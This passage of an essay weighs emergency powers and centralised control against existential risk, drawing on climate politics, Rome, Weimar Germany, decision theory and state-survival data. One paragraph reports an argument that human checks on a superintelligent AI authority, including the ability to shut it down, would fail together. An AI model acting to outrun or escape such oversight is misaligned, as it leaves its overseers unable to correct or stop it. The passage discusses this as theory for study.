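2. Democracy and individual rights cannot last long without basic safety.
3. So if they prevent a government from averting a grave threat, safety takes priority.
4. Climate change is such a threat, or may soon become one.
5. If rights and democratic procedures stand in the way of adequate climate action, legitimacy may require a government to relax or suspend them.

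His examples include restricting meat, censoring climate disinformation, barring candidates with a history of climate denial, and creating an institution that could overturn referendums against carbon taxes. Each measure would be justified only if nothing else would work at the required speed or scale, it had a reasonable chance of success, and it went no further than the crisis required. He offers the argument as a warning to prevent such emergencies, and he denies that a good climate record alone could make a fully authoritarian regime legitimate.

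The second premise is plausible, but it shows only that democracy needs safety, not that suspending democracy would provide it. Mittiga treats whether democratic or authoritarian governments perform better as an empirical question outside his scope. Lazar and Wallace object that works he cites in a footnote suggest that democracies do better, particularly those with little corruption. Mittiga (2025) answers in *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger* that the few existing studies show no clear advantage for any type of regime, and that corruption or economic development seems to matter more. If he is right, nobody yet has the evidence that his own tests of necessity and success require.

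*Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation* also disputes calling climate change an "emergency". Lazar and Wallace argue that emergency powers in law are for threats that are sudden and temporary as well as urgent and dangerous, because such threats leave no time to legislate. Climate change does leave time. They infer that people who want emergency rule believe democracies are unwilling to act rather than unable to. They add that no state could call such rule necessary unless the other key states adopted it too, since one country cannot stop global warming alone.

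*Democracy and Climate Action* criticises Mittiga's article for sometimes seeming to be about authoritarian regimes and sometimes about authoritarian policies that a democracy might adopt. He clarified in later replies that he means policies. The difference matters because voters can reverse a harsh policy at the next election if elections are still fair. But barring candidates and overturning referendums would make it harder for voters to reverse other policies.

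Existing democracies and authoritarian states are not the only options. *A Strange Defense of Climate Democracy* (Ellis, 2025) rejects the choice between them, as well as the view that climate change is an ordinary policy problem. Mittiga now puts his hopes in disruptive protest and in citizens' assemblies with legal authority, ideally with members chosen by lot.

### Acting for people who do not exist yet

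Flood victims can vote out a government that failed to protect them, but people who will live in 2300 cannot consent to what anyone does for them now, or question or dismiss those who do it. They therefore cannot be what Bovens calls a forum, the body to which those in power must justify their conduct. A ruler who claims to act for future people will hear no objections from them, and the more of them he expects to exist, the larger the sacrifices he can demand from the living. However, today's voters do not answer to future people either, and may pass burdens on to them.

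Under Mittiga's first premise, a peaceful and prosperous state already lacks foundational legitimacy if it could not respond to a plausible future threat. He mentions officials who represent later generations, such as the Future Generations Commissioner in Wales. Living people choose these officials and can replace them, which makes the representation imperfect but gives some protection against an official who is wrong about what future people need. Future people would presumably also want institutions they could change, so their interests give no simple reason to abolish elections.

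### Should the public decide which existential risks to take?

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue for democratic control of research on existential risk and policies to reduce it. They mainly criticise the "techno-utopian approach", which counts the loss of a vast, technologically advanced future as the great catastrophe to avoid. They think few people share this view, and they fear that someone who did could justify almost anything that seemed to protect such a future. They want deliberative assemblies to examine policies for reducing risk, and a wider group of ordinary citizens to approve them.

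Cremer and Kemp argue, partly on moral grounds, that the future of the species is a communal project, so everyone should have a say in which risks to run. They also think democracies make better judgements. They cite Hong and Page, who used a mathematical model and simulations to show that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of individually better ones, and Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who applies this result to democracy. Finally, they argue that voters can block extreme measures, because people who would bear the harm are unlikely to approve it for a speculative gain. They point out that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely, and that surveys find little public support for using nuclear weapons.

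Cremer and Kemp's best evidence about secrecy also comes from nuclear weapons. In the United States, fear of a sudden war led to a system in which the president alone can order a launch. Richard Nixon boasted that he could pick up the telephone and 70 million people would be dead in twenty-five minutes. The same fear justified unprecedented military secrecy, but Cremer and Kemp doubt that this secrecy did much to stop the weapons from spreading. They call it the "Stomp Reflex" when governments use emergency powers in a crisis to reassert and conceal their authority.

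Cremer and Kemp's case has several problems. They call mass surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution", although he does not recommend building it. Their argument from diversity is weaker than it looks, because Hong and Page's model assumes that all members of the group rank the possible solutions in the same way, whereas Cremer and Kemp want democracy largely because people disagree about which futures are good. Famine is also a poor guide to extinction, because voters who see people going hungry can punish the government, but there would be no voters left after an extinction.

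The public also sometimes rejects protective measures. Mittiga's examples include Washington State's vote against a carbon tax and the protests against mask rules during the COVID-19 pandemic. One country's voters do not represent foreigners who face the same danger, and assemblies are bad at making fast or secret decisions. These are good reasons not to put every decision to a public vote, but much weaker reasons to exempt decision-makers from later review, since a body that answered to nobody would not represent foreigners or future people any better.

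### Rome and the six-month dictator

Supporters of emergency rule can point to the Roman dictatorship, which worked for about three centuries. The Roman Republic normally had two consuls, who could block each other. When an invasion or a riot called for a single commander, a consul, usually on the Senate's advice, named a dictator for a particular task. Sometimes the task was only to hold an election. The dictator had to step down when he finished his task, or after six months at the latest. The consuls stayed in office under him. In the most famous story, which is partly legend, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC, rescued a trapped army and resigned after about two weeks. The Romans appointed dozens of dictators in this period, and none is known to have used the office to become a permanent ruler.

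A dictator's six-month term was long enough for a campaign in Italy, but Rome's later wars took place overseas and lasted for years. After 202 BC the Romans stopped appointing dictators. Sulla revived the title in 82 BC, after winning a civil war. A law made him dictator, with no time limit, to write laws and set the republic in order. He published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill, but he later resigned. Julius Caesar held the office for eleven days in 49 BC, received it for ten years in 46 BC and took it for life in 44 BC, shortly before a group of senators killed him.

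Cremer and Kemp list the fall of the Roman Republic among the political declines that normalising emergency powers helped cause. The Roman dictatorship is a poor example of this, because nobody had held the office for 120 years when Sulla revived it. By then, generals with loyal armies were stronger than the institutions that had once enforced the limit on a dictator's term. Sulla's task of setting the republic in order also had no obvious end point.

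### Rossiter's conditions and Article 48

The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter studied emergency government in Rome and in four modern democracies, including Weimar Germany. In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948) he concluded that democracies need it in grave crises, and he set eleven conditions for it. The main ones are:

- The emergency regime is indispensable for preserving the state and its constitutional order.
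- The people who will hold the powers decide neither when the regime begins nor when it ends.
- The government provides for its termination from the start.
- The people in charge act within the law, do no more than the crisis requires and make no permanent changes.
- They remain responsible for everything they do.
- The regime ends with the crisis, and the country returns as fully as possible to its earlier condition.

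Rossiter was not optimistic about a full return to pre-crisis government. He thought, as Mittiga notes, that large crises inevitably change a country's government, usually for the worse.

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 Weimar constitution shows what can go wrong when the same person declares an emergency and holds the emergency powers. If public order was seriously disturbed or endangered, the president could take the necessary measures, use the army and suspend seven basic rights, including free speech and personal liberty. He had to inform the Reichstag (parliament) without delay and withdraw the measures if it demanded this, but another article let him dissolve the Reichstag. In July 1930 the Reichstag rejected the government's emergency budget decrees, so President Hindenburg dissolved it and reissued them. In 1932 he signed about sixty emergency decrees, while the Reichstag passed five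 laws. On 28 February 1933, the day after a fire in the Reichstag building, he suspended civil liberties "until further notice" at the Nazis' urging, and the decree stayed in force until 1945.

Lazar and Wallace argue that routine use of Article 48 had made rule by decree seem normal and democracy look like a failure. This is probably right, but the article's earlier record is more favourable. Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used it more than 130 times, including against armed uprisings and during the hyperinflation of 1923, and the republic survived his presidency. By the summer of 1932, Nazis and Communists together held a majority of the seats in parliament, and no wording of Article 48 could have made that majority willing to support a democratic government.

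### What the cross-country studies found

About 90% of countries have emergency provisions in their constitutions, up from around 70% at the end of the Second World War, according to *Contracting for Catastrophe*. In *Emergencies*, the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) asked whether such provisions save lives in natural disasters, using up to 1,511 observations from up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on how easily a government can declare an emergency and which powers it gains by doing so, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the press. They then compared deaths, controlling for factors including the number of people affected, income, population and type of government.

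Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more people died in disasters where constitutions gave the executive more emergency powers, and that the power to suspend rights contributed most to this result. How easily a government could declare an emergency had no clear overall effect on deaths. Bjørnskov and Voigt suspect that governments use disasters as a pretext for other aims. But they found no significant difference between governments that had declared an emergency and those that had not. This makes it harder to blame the powers themselves, since a power that nobody invoked can hardly have obstructed a rescue. Countries with permissive constitutions may also have worse building codes or less competent officials. The study is better evidence against the claim that concentrated powers save lives than for the claim that they cause deaths.

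The same two economists found that countries under a state of emergency after a terrorist attack were more likely to suffer further attacks. This too is hard to interpret, because governments presumably declare emergencies where they expect more violence. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Some of the leaders who declared emergencies may have already been planning to weaken democracy and wanted an excuse.

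Legal limits seem to have some effect. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments declare emergencies more often where the constitution makes it easier, and most often where it has no emergency provisions. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali classified 115 of 853 declarations (about 13%) as unlawful. Autocratic governments were more likely than democratic ones to break their own constitutions, and unlawful emergencies were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters.

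### COVID-19 and the return of powers

The pandemic allowed an unusually good comparison of governments, because nearly all of them faced the same virus at about the same time. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments had declared a state of emergency, almost exactly half of all sovereign governments. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) found in *This time is different?* that political incentives largely explained which governments did so, and that many used the pandemic as a pretext to restrict the media. Serbia's government banned gatherings of more than 100 people, then argued that parliament could not meet to confirm the state of emergency. Counting formal declarations also misses cases such as India, where the government imposed a national lockdown by executive decree without declaring an emergency or involving parliament.

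*The Bound Executive* (2021) finds that in many countries, legislatures, courts and regional governments nevertheless went on constraining the executive during the first months of the pandemic. The paper tests the common view that only the executive can act in a crisis and that legal checks then disappear.

Many governments later gave back their emergency powers. Italy, the first to declare an emergency, ended it in March 2022 after 26 months. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired the same month, and the US Congress voted to end the national emergency in 2023. Spain's Constitutional Court ruled in 2021 that the government had acted unconstitutionally in its first lockdown. Britain's parliament postponed elections throughout the Second World War, but voters removed Winston Churchill's government at the next election, in July 1945.

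Hungary's government, by contrast, kept its emergency powers. Before its pandemic emergency ended in 2022, it declared another over the war in Ukraine, which it then extended repeatedly. A government can keep emergency powers without breaking any rule about ending an emergency, as long as it can always find a reason to declare another.

### A threat with no end date

When rulers gave power back, people could usually tell that the danger had passed because the invaders had left, the war was over or the hospitals were coping. Many of the dangers used to argue for long-run control have no such clear end. On Bostrom's timing argument, a government would have to declare an emergency before anything had happened, and it could never be sure that the emergency was over, because nobody can un-invent a technology.

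Mittiga compares climate change to an asteroid that will probably hit the Earth by the end of the century unless many states act immediately and keep working for decades. He would call this an emergency even though it is neither sudden nor brief. The asteroid might well justify extraordinary efforts, but decades of work leave plenty of time for parliaments to pass laws and voters to reconsider them. The emergency also ends when the asteroid hits or misses. If the danger is a technology that somebody might misuse in any future year, it has no end date, so a rule that measures must be proportionate to the crisis permits permanent measures.

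The risk of abuse also grows the longer emergency powers last. Suppose there is a constant 2% chance each year that the people who hold these powers will refuse to return them. The risk is about 1% over six months and about 87% over a century. Regular renewal votes would help only if the people voting were prepared to say no. In 1979 Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran, and every later president has renewed it. That emergency mainly authorises economic sanctions, but it shows how easily renewal becomes routine. After several generations, nobody would remember the conditions Rossiter wanted restored.

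Someone who wants emergency powers against a permanent danger is proposing a permanent form of government. Hobbes was open about this and never meant his sovereign to step down. His modern successors also have to defend their proposals as permanent governments, and explain who could remove the people in charge.

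## When does centralisation make a system harder to destroy?

A permanent government set up for the sake of survival has to make civilisation harder to destroy, not just last a long time itself. Whether centralising control helps depends mostly on how many separate things must go wrong before everything is lost.

Suppose ten independent units, such as laboratories, states or settlements, each have a 2% chance of a fatal failure per century. If any one failure destroys everybody, people survive the century only if all ten units avoid failure. The probability of that is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so the risk is about 18%. If one surviving unit is enough to carry on, people die out only if all ten fail, which has a probability of 0.02^10, or about one in 100 quadrillion. That number is too small to be credible in the real world, because a single event such as a large asteroid impact could destroy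 all ten units together. If such a shock has a probability of 1%, the total risk is about 1%, almost all of it from the shock.

Now suppose that one central body takes over from the ten units, and that its risk of fatal failure is 5%, common shock included.

| What it takes to destroy everyone | Ten units | Ten units plus a 1% common shock | One central body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one failure | 18% | 19% | 5% |
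| Any two failures | 1.6% | 2.6% | 5% |
| All ten failures | practically zero | 1% | 5% |

The central body cuts the risk of disaster by almost three-quarters if one failure is enough to cause it, but makes the risk five times higher if all ten units must fail. Ten units that nobody controls are already safer than the central body if a disaster takes two independent failures.

All these figures are invented, and the 5% is the hardest to estimate. It includes about 2% from the ten laboratories, if strict inspection reduced each one's risk from 2% to 0.2%, another 1% from the common shock, and about 2% for the chance that the central body itself goes badly wrong. Nobody has measured that last chance for a body with worldwide power, because none has ever existed. But we can still use the model to see how reliable such a body would need to be. It could be quite bad and still reduce the risk where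 one failure destroys everyone, but if one survivor is enough, it would have to be almost perfect just to match the ten units, unless it could also deflect the asteroid.

### Which dangers are of which kind?

A contagious virus is dangerous if any one laboratory lets it out. In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at the medical school in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox, which had almost certainly escaped from a laboratory in her building. Dozens of laboratories had held the virus a few years earlier. By 1984 all but two had destroyed their stocks or handed them over, which left fewer places from which the virus could escape.

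Crop seeds are the opposite case, because one surviving collection is enough. When the Syrian war cut researchers off from a seed bank near Aleppo, they rebuilt the collection with duplicates from the Svalbard vault in Norway. A civilisation with many separate parts can also outlive local famines, floods and civil wars. Supervolcanoes and nuclear winter can hit many parts at once, so extra parts protect against them only if some are far enough away or well enough supplied.

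Keeping the remaining smallpox stocks in two repositories instead of one protects researchers against losing the virus, but it also doubles the number of places that might release it.

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) gave these patterns their usual names in a study of public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contribute. Under the weakest-link rule, a community gets only the smallest contribution any member makes, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. The best-shot rule gives it the largest contribution instead, as when any member might win a single prize that everyone needs. Economists had normally assumed that a community gets the sum of its members' contributions.

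Hirshleifer's results complicate the case for a central enforcer. Voluntary provision falls short by much less under the weakest-link rule than under the ordinary sum, and by more under the best-shot rule. People who neglect their link lower everyone's protection, including their own, and cannot rely on their neighbours to make up for it, as they could with a best-shot good. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in the laboratory and found, as predicted, the least free riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot goods. Hirshleifer thought the weakest-link rule also explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on everyone doing their duty.

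So the dangers that seem to call for central control are partly the ones where self-interest already encourages care. By contrast, a refuge or an asteroid survey, which only one party needs to provide, may never be provided because everyone waits for someone else. American taxpayers fund the surveys that find the great majority of near-Earth asteroids, and the rest of the world benefits for free. However, Hirshleifer's reasoning applies only to people who want the chain to hold, not to the few who want to break it, so the "easy nukes" case is much harder than that of careless laboratories.

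### The unilateralist's curse

Even people with good intentions can be the weakest link. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide that it would do more harm than good, but one disagrees and goes ahead, which cools the whole planet.

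In their model, *N* agents all want the common good, and an act has a true value *V* that nobody knows. Each agent estimates *V* with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If *V* is negative and each agent has a chance *p* of wrongly thinking it positive, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, the same formula as for the easily made weapon, although here nobody is malicious.

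Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and the harm equals one standard deviation of those errors. A single agent then makes the mistake 16% of the time. The chance rises to about 50% with four agents and 97% with twenty. The group can make the mistake even though no individual is biased, because the most optimistic member decides for everyone.

Bostrom and colleagues also give real cases. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia, where many other people could have done the same, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might make a bomb and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he disclosed the idea because he feared a German bomb, and this started Britain's atomic project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues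 think it may be too soon to judge whether he was wrong to speak.

A veto causes the same problem in reverse. If any one of five well-meaning members can block a measure, the most pessimistic member decides. With errors the same size as before, there is a 58% chance that at least one member will block a measure as good as the earlier act was bad. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council are in this position whenever they judge a measure on its merits, though they often vote according to their own interests.

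Bostrom and colleagues consider several cures, and most of them need no ruler. Agents can share their evidence, or each can ask what the act is probably worth given that everyone else has declined. Under their assumptions, four agents using the second approach should each act only if their estimate is above 1, rather than above zero. That reduces the chance of the mistake from 50% to about 9% without any communication, and an act with an equally large benefit still has a 94% chance of going ahead. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* likewise objects to the common view that the curse affects independent agents even when they allow for it.

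A group could also let its tallest member decide. This rule is arbitrary, but it works well because it removes the optimists' advantage. In a group of five, the tallest member makes the mistake 16% of the time, compared with 58% if everyone is free to act. A majority vote of the five leads to it only 3% of the time. Both rules help by centralising the decision, and the vote does better because more than one person judges it.

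These cures work only on people who will accept them. Bostrom and colleagues describe a country that votes on geoengineering but intends to go ahead whatever the result. A central enforcer could stop it, which is an advantage, but being able to enforce a verdict does not make it more accurate.

The model also assumes that the agents' errors are independent, and it doesn't measure how often lone action has turned out well. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends such people and observes that those who mention the curse often want to stop somebody else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues reply that memorable successes may hide many forgotten failures, and that lone action could have been good for humanity in the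 past because people were otherwise too deferential. Neither side has counted the cases. The defence is in any case weaker for irreversible acts, because good results on average would not help after a fatal mistake.

### Two approvals or one?

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) examines how the arrangement of fallible decision-makers affects an organisation's mistakes. It compares a hierarchy, where a project needs approval from two managers in turn, with a polyarchy, where either manager can approve it alone. Suppose each manager independently accepts 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones.

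| Arrangement | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy: both must approve | 64% | 9% |
| One manager decides alone | 80% | 30% |
| Polyarchy: either may approve | 96% | 51% |

If bad projects are catastrophic, the hierarchy is clearly better than the polyarchy. The gain comes from adding a veto rather than from concentrating power, so the word "hierarchy" is misleading here. A ruler who can overrule every subordinate is like the manager who decides alone and accepts 30% of the bad projects.

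The lone manager's expected results are always exactly halfway between those of the other two arrangements, whatever the acceptance rates. Leaving aside speed and salaries, a single decider can therefore never beat both. Requiring a second approval is better if false approvals are the bigger worry, while letting a second person approve what the first rejects is better if missed opportunities are.

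Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, worked out how many approvals a committee should require. The best rule is the smallest number at which an approved project is worth accepting on average. A simple majority is best if half the projects are good, members are as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one, and both errors do equal harm. If bad projects are more common or more damaging, the committee should require more approvals, and a small committee may need to be unanimous.

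This can mean rejecting most good projects. Suppose that half of all projects are good, but a bad one does a thousand times as much harm as a good one does good. With the acceptance rates above, a project would need eight independent approvals to be worth the risk. Only about 17% of good projects would pass, along with about seven in every 100,000 bad ones.

Vetoes also protect only against doing the wrong thing. If the danger is that nobody responds to an outbreak, requiring two approvals blocks 36% of good responses. Anyone in a building can set off the fire alarm, but launching a missile usually takes two officers, which makes sense because a false alarm does far less harm than a mistaken launch.

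### The effect of a single bad ruler

A society's roads, schools and armies reflect the average quality of a great many decisions, many of which are neither permissions nor vetoes. Sah compares this to an inheritance divided among investment managers of varying ability. If the managers are chosen at random and work independently, the expected return is the same with one manager as with ten, but the actual return varies much more with one. He infers that centralised societies should do very well or very badly more often than others.

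The variation matters if there is a level below which a society cannot recover. Suppose a ruler's performance follows a bell curve, and a society collapses if overall performance falls more than 1.5 standard deviations below average. The chance of collapse is about 7% with one ruler and about one in a million with ten independent rulers who share power equally. Sah's own example of such a threshold is a country that loses its credit rating and then cannot afford the investment it needs to recover.

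The same calculation can favour a single ruler in a desperate situation. If a society will collapse unless it performs 1.5 standard deviations above average, one ruler has a 7% chance of saving it and ten rulers have almost none. People who want to rule alone therefore have a reason to describe the situation as desperate.

Supporters of strong government answer that a society with few rulers can choose them more carefully. China ran demanding examinations for its officials for most of two millennia. Sah accepts that selection by merit is better than bribery, but he doubts it solves the problem, because candidates learn to pass the test and the test keeps selecting for qualities that mattered in the past. A larger group of rulers is more likely to include somebody with the ability that turns out to matter. Sah also reports from his work with Stiglitz that the quality of managers varies more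 when a few of them appoint all the successors, since a bad manager then appoints many more bad ones.

### When failures aren't independent

Dividing control among many units protects a system much less if the same thing can defeat all of them. In the 1840s hundreds of thousands of Irish smallholders made their own decisions about planting, but many depended on one variety of potato, the Lumper. It had little resistance to the blight that arrived in 1845, and about a million people died. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers belonging to airlines, hospitals and banks with no common management.

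Approvals can be correlated too. If the second manager in Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy always copies the first, the two accept 30% of bad projects, the same share as one manager would alone. If the correlation between their verdicts on bad projects is 0.5, they accept 19.5%. A ruler who appoints the members of a supposedly independent committee can therefore remove most of the value of its vetoes without formally abolishing any of them.

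Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that the checks on any authority far more intelligent than the people it governed, such as a superintelligent AI with limited powers, would weaken together. Legislatures and courts can check a central bank separately because each can understand roughly what the bank is doing. If nobody could follow the authority's reasoning, people would be less able to demand explanations, contest decisions or shut the authority down, because all three depend on the same human ability to oversee it. The argument is theoretical, but Rost identifies a common shock that is easy to miss because the institutions would still look separate on paper.

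Central control can sometimes make failures more independent by stopping a danger from spreading between places, so that each has its own chance of surviving. New Zealand's government closed the border in March 2020 and kept COVID-19 largely out of the country until the second half of 2021, when vaccines were available. Someone has to enforce such a barrier, but a government that controls only its own border can do it.

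### Can one controller keep up?

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, gave a general reason to doubt that one controller can handle everything. His law of requisite variety, from the 1950s, concerns a regulator that responds to disturbances to keep an outcome within acceptable limits. Suppose there are twenty kinds of emergency and the regulator has five possible responses. If no response produces the same result in two different emergencies, even the best choice of responses leaves at least four different outcomes, when perhaps only one is acceptable. Under the same condition, the number of outcomes is always at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

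Ashby concluded that Hitler's power to regulate Germany, often described as total, amounted to that of one man. A dictator can give orders to millions of officials, who can respond to far more situations than he can. If they use their own judgement, control is less centralised than it looks, and if they wait for instructions, it is again limited to what one man can regulate. Chin and colleagues count time and reach as part of a controller's variety, so a body with every legal power may still lack control if it learns of an outbreak a week late.

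The law of requisite variety does not show that dispersed control is better. A well-staffed central agency may have more responses than a hundred poor ones, and a hundred agencies that all respond in the same way have no more variety than one. For a narrow task such as guarding two freezers of smallpox, one body may have all the variety it needs. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* also warns against the popular version of the law, in which a controller always needs as many responses as there are disturbances. Some disturbances die out on their own, which is called buffering. A bacterium can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. Grain stores and spare hospital beds similarly reduce the number of emergencies a society has to manage.

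### Ostrom and polycentric governance

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent decades studying polycentric arrangements, in which many formally independent centres of decision-making overlap. When reformers in the 1970s wanted to merge America's small police departments into large ones, she and her colleagues compared departments that served similar neighbourhoods in several cities. They did not find one case where a large centralised department did better across their measures. But the best size depended on the service, as metropolitan areas were more efficient when only a few producers supplied radio communications and crime laboratories.

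Ostrom argued in *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change* that policies adopted only at the global level are unlikely to create enough trust for people and firms to cooperate. She also argued that recommending a single government to solve the problem is inherently weak because of free riding. Creating a world body would itself require cooperation among the states that had failed to cooperate on emissions.

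Ostrom (2010) recognised that her approach, applied to climate policy, could lead to inconsistent rules, poor certification, gaming and free riding, and to leakage, where a polluter moves to a place with weaker rules. Leakage wastes part of the effort to cut carbon dioxide, but a single laboratory working with a pathogen that could kill billions could undo all efforts to contain it by moving to the most permissive country. Ostrom's evidence also comes from police departments and irrigation systems, which fail in small ways that their neighbours can learn from, so it is much weaker for a danger that leaves no chance to learn from a mistake.

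### Is fragmented power always more resilient?

Some people who worry about existential risk argue that civilisation is more resilient the more its power is fragmented. They compare it to a body, which survives the death of any one cell. In their view, the gravest dangers come from a few people or, in future, a few AI systems having enormous destructive power. If no person or machine had much power, even a malevolent one could do little harm.

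Spreading power among more people makes a system harder to destroy if each person holds only part of that power, but easier to destroy if each holds all of it. Suppose ten people, each with an independent 2% chance of turning murderous, have charge of a weapon that could destroy everyone. If each holds one-tenth of the launch code, all ten must turn murderous before anyone can use it. If each holds the whole code, one is enough, and the risk is about 18%. Cheap destructive technology is dangerous because it gives many people the whole power to destroy, and abolishing central authority would not divide that power again.

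The comparison with living things supports a more limited claim. A single cell can kill a body of some thirty trillion cells by turning cancerous. Bodies mostly avoid this because a cell usually needs several separate mutations first, and because immune cells kill many of the cells that go wrong. These defences are extensive, even though no single organ controls them all.

Dividing power also raises the risk that nobody can use it. If each of the ten people has a 2% chance of losing their part of the code, there is an 18% chance that the code becomes unusable, which is serious if it operates a defence. Cryptographers solved the technical part of this problem in 1979 with schemes that let a chosen number of holders use the code without the rest. If any three of the ten can act together, the risk of misuse is below 0.1% and the risk of losing the code is negligible. But these figures are correct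 only if the holders are independent, and a government that could threaten or replace three of them would control the whole code.

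## Do centralised states and institutions last longer?

The figures in these models are invented, but historians have dates for when several hundred real states began and ended. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) used such dates in *The vulnerability of aging states* to test whether states become more likely to end as they age.

### Do states age?

Their method, survival analysis, comes from the study of deaths in people and breakdowns in machines, and estimates the hazard rate at each age. If the rate is constant, an old state is as likely to end in the next year as a young one. With a constant rate of 0.5% a year, for example, half of all states would be gone after about 139 years, and half of the rest after another 139. An earlier study of 42 ancient empires by the scientist Samuel Arbesman found this kind of pattern.

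Scheffer and colleagues found something different in a larger sample of 324 pre-modern states. The hazard rate rose for about two centuries and then levelled off. Luke Kemp, a co-author of the study and of *Democratising Risk*, explains in *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (Bangladesh Post, 2025) how they checked this result. They found a similar pattern in a second database of 291 polities, and when they excluded dynasties, which often end because a family quarrels over the succession. Because many dates are disputed, they used both high and low estimates.

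According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), a person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, so very few people live past 100. But a state's risk of collapse stops rising, which allows a few states to last for millennia.

Kemp and his colleagues suggest that states might lose resilience because inequality grows, elites fight each other, officials take more from the population, or farmers exhaust the land. But lifespans alone cannot show which of these matters. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (2021) provides separate evidence that some societies weakened before they fell. It used yearly records of building activity in what is now the south-western United States. Before each major upheaval, Pueblo societies showed signs of "critical slowing down", meaning that they took longer to recover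 from disturbances. They could then collapse in a drought that an earlier generation had survived.

The survival analysis does not compare centralised states with dispersed ones. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) defines a state as a set of centralised institutions that extract resources by coercion and impose rules on the people of a territory, so every state in the data is centralised to some degree. Kemp excluded city-states and stateless peoples, which include many of the societies where power was most dispersed. He also dropped 30 polities, including the Maya and the Venetian Empire, because their dates or statehood were too uncertain, so the data omit Venice's history of about a thousand years as a republic.

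The dates also mix very different kinds of ending. Mycenaean Greece lost its government, its writing and much of its population, but Rome's change from a republic to an empire also counts as an ending, as does a coup that replaces one Chinese dynasty with another. A kingdom can therefore be counted as ending when its royal family loses the throne, while a republic can change its rulers every year and still count as the same state.

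On average, however, these states became more likely to end over their first two centuries, which counts against the expectation that a strong state becomes safer as it gains experience. An institution set up to guard against a permanent danger would have to outlast almost all of them.

### One enemy or several?

Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, come closer to comparing centralised with dispersed rule. Between AD 0 and 1800, a single authority ruled China for 1,008 years in total. After the fall of Rome, nobody held a large part of Europe together for more than a few decades, and by 1300 the continent had 114 independent states. The three economists think the difference came partly from the directions from which each region was threatened.

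In their model, a continent is a straight line with people spread evenly along it. Each government taxes its own stretch, chooses a capital and pays for an army. The army weakens with distance from the capital, and its cost rises faster than its size. If too few people are protected from invaders, a revolution overthrows every government.

Suppose that holding a frontier takes an army with a strength of 10 at the frontier, that an army loses 10 units of strength over the distance from the middle of the continent to either end, and that an army costs the square of its strength before any loss. If invaders come from only one side, an empire can put its capital on that frontier, avoid that loss and pay 100. A small state there would need the same army but could tax only half the continent, and it would also have to arm against its neighbour, so it may well go bankrupt where the empire would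 not.

If invaders come from both sides, an empire with its capital in the middle needs an army of 20, which costs 400. Two states with capitals on their own frontiers pay 100 each, plus whatever they spend competing with each other. A single empire is therefore better at surviving one severe threat, while several states are better at surviving threats from different directions, if armies weaken quickly with distance.

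China was close to the case of a one-sided threat. Sea, mountains and rainforest protected most of its borders, and every major invasion before 1800 came from the north, where mounted nomads could attack and then retreat into the steppe. Europe faced Vikings from the north, Arabs and Berbers from the south, and Magyars and Mongols from the east, but it was further from the steppe.

Ko and his colleagues tested the Chinese half of this account using about 2,000 years of records, divided into decades. An extra nomadic attack was associated with a slightly lower chance of political unity in the same decade, presumably because invasions break up governments before people build larger ones. In the long run, however, each extra attack per decade was associated with a 6.3 to 8.3 percentage point higher chance of unity. This association is substantial, since China suffered 2.5 attacks in an average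 decade.

The location of capitals also fits the model. China was united for 1,418 years, and for 84% of that time its capital was Chang'an or Beijing, both near the northern frontier. Under the Han dynasty, only about 4% of the population lived in the region around Chang'an, so emperors did not choose it for being central to the population. Roman emperors likewise left Rome for cities nearer the fighting as the threats to their borders grew.

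### What unity cost China

The model also predicts that an empire will tax its people less than competing states will. Even when no outsider threatens them, competing states must keep large armies, whereas an empire needs only enough soldiers to prevent a revolution. It can also placate people it leaves unprotected by lowering their taxes. In 1750 European governments collected an average of 58 grams of silver per person, compared with about 12 grams in China. Lower taxes and fewer wars between neighbours allowed China's population to grow faster in peacetime.

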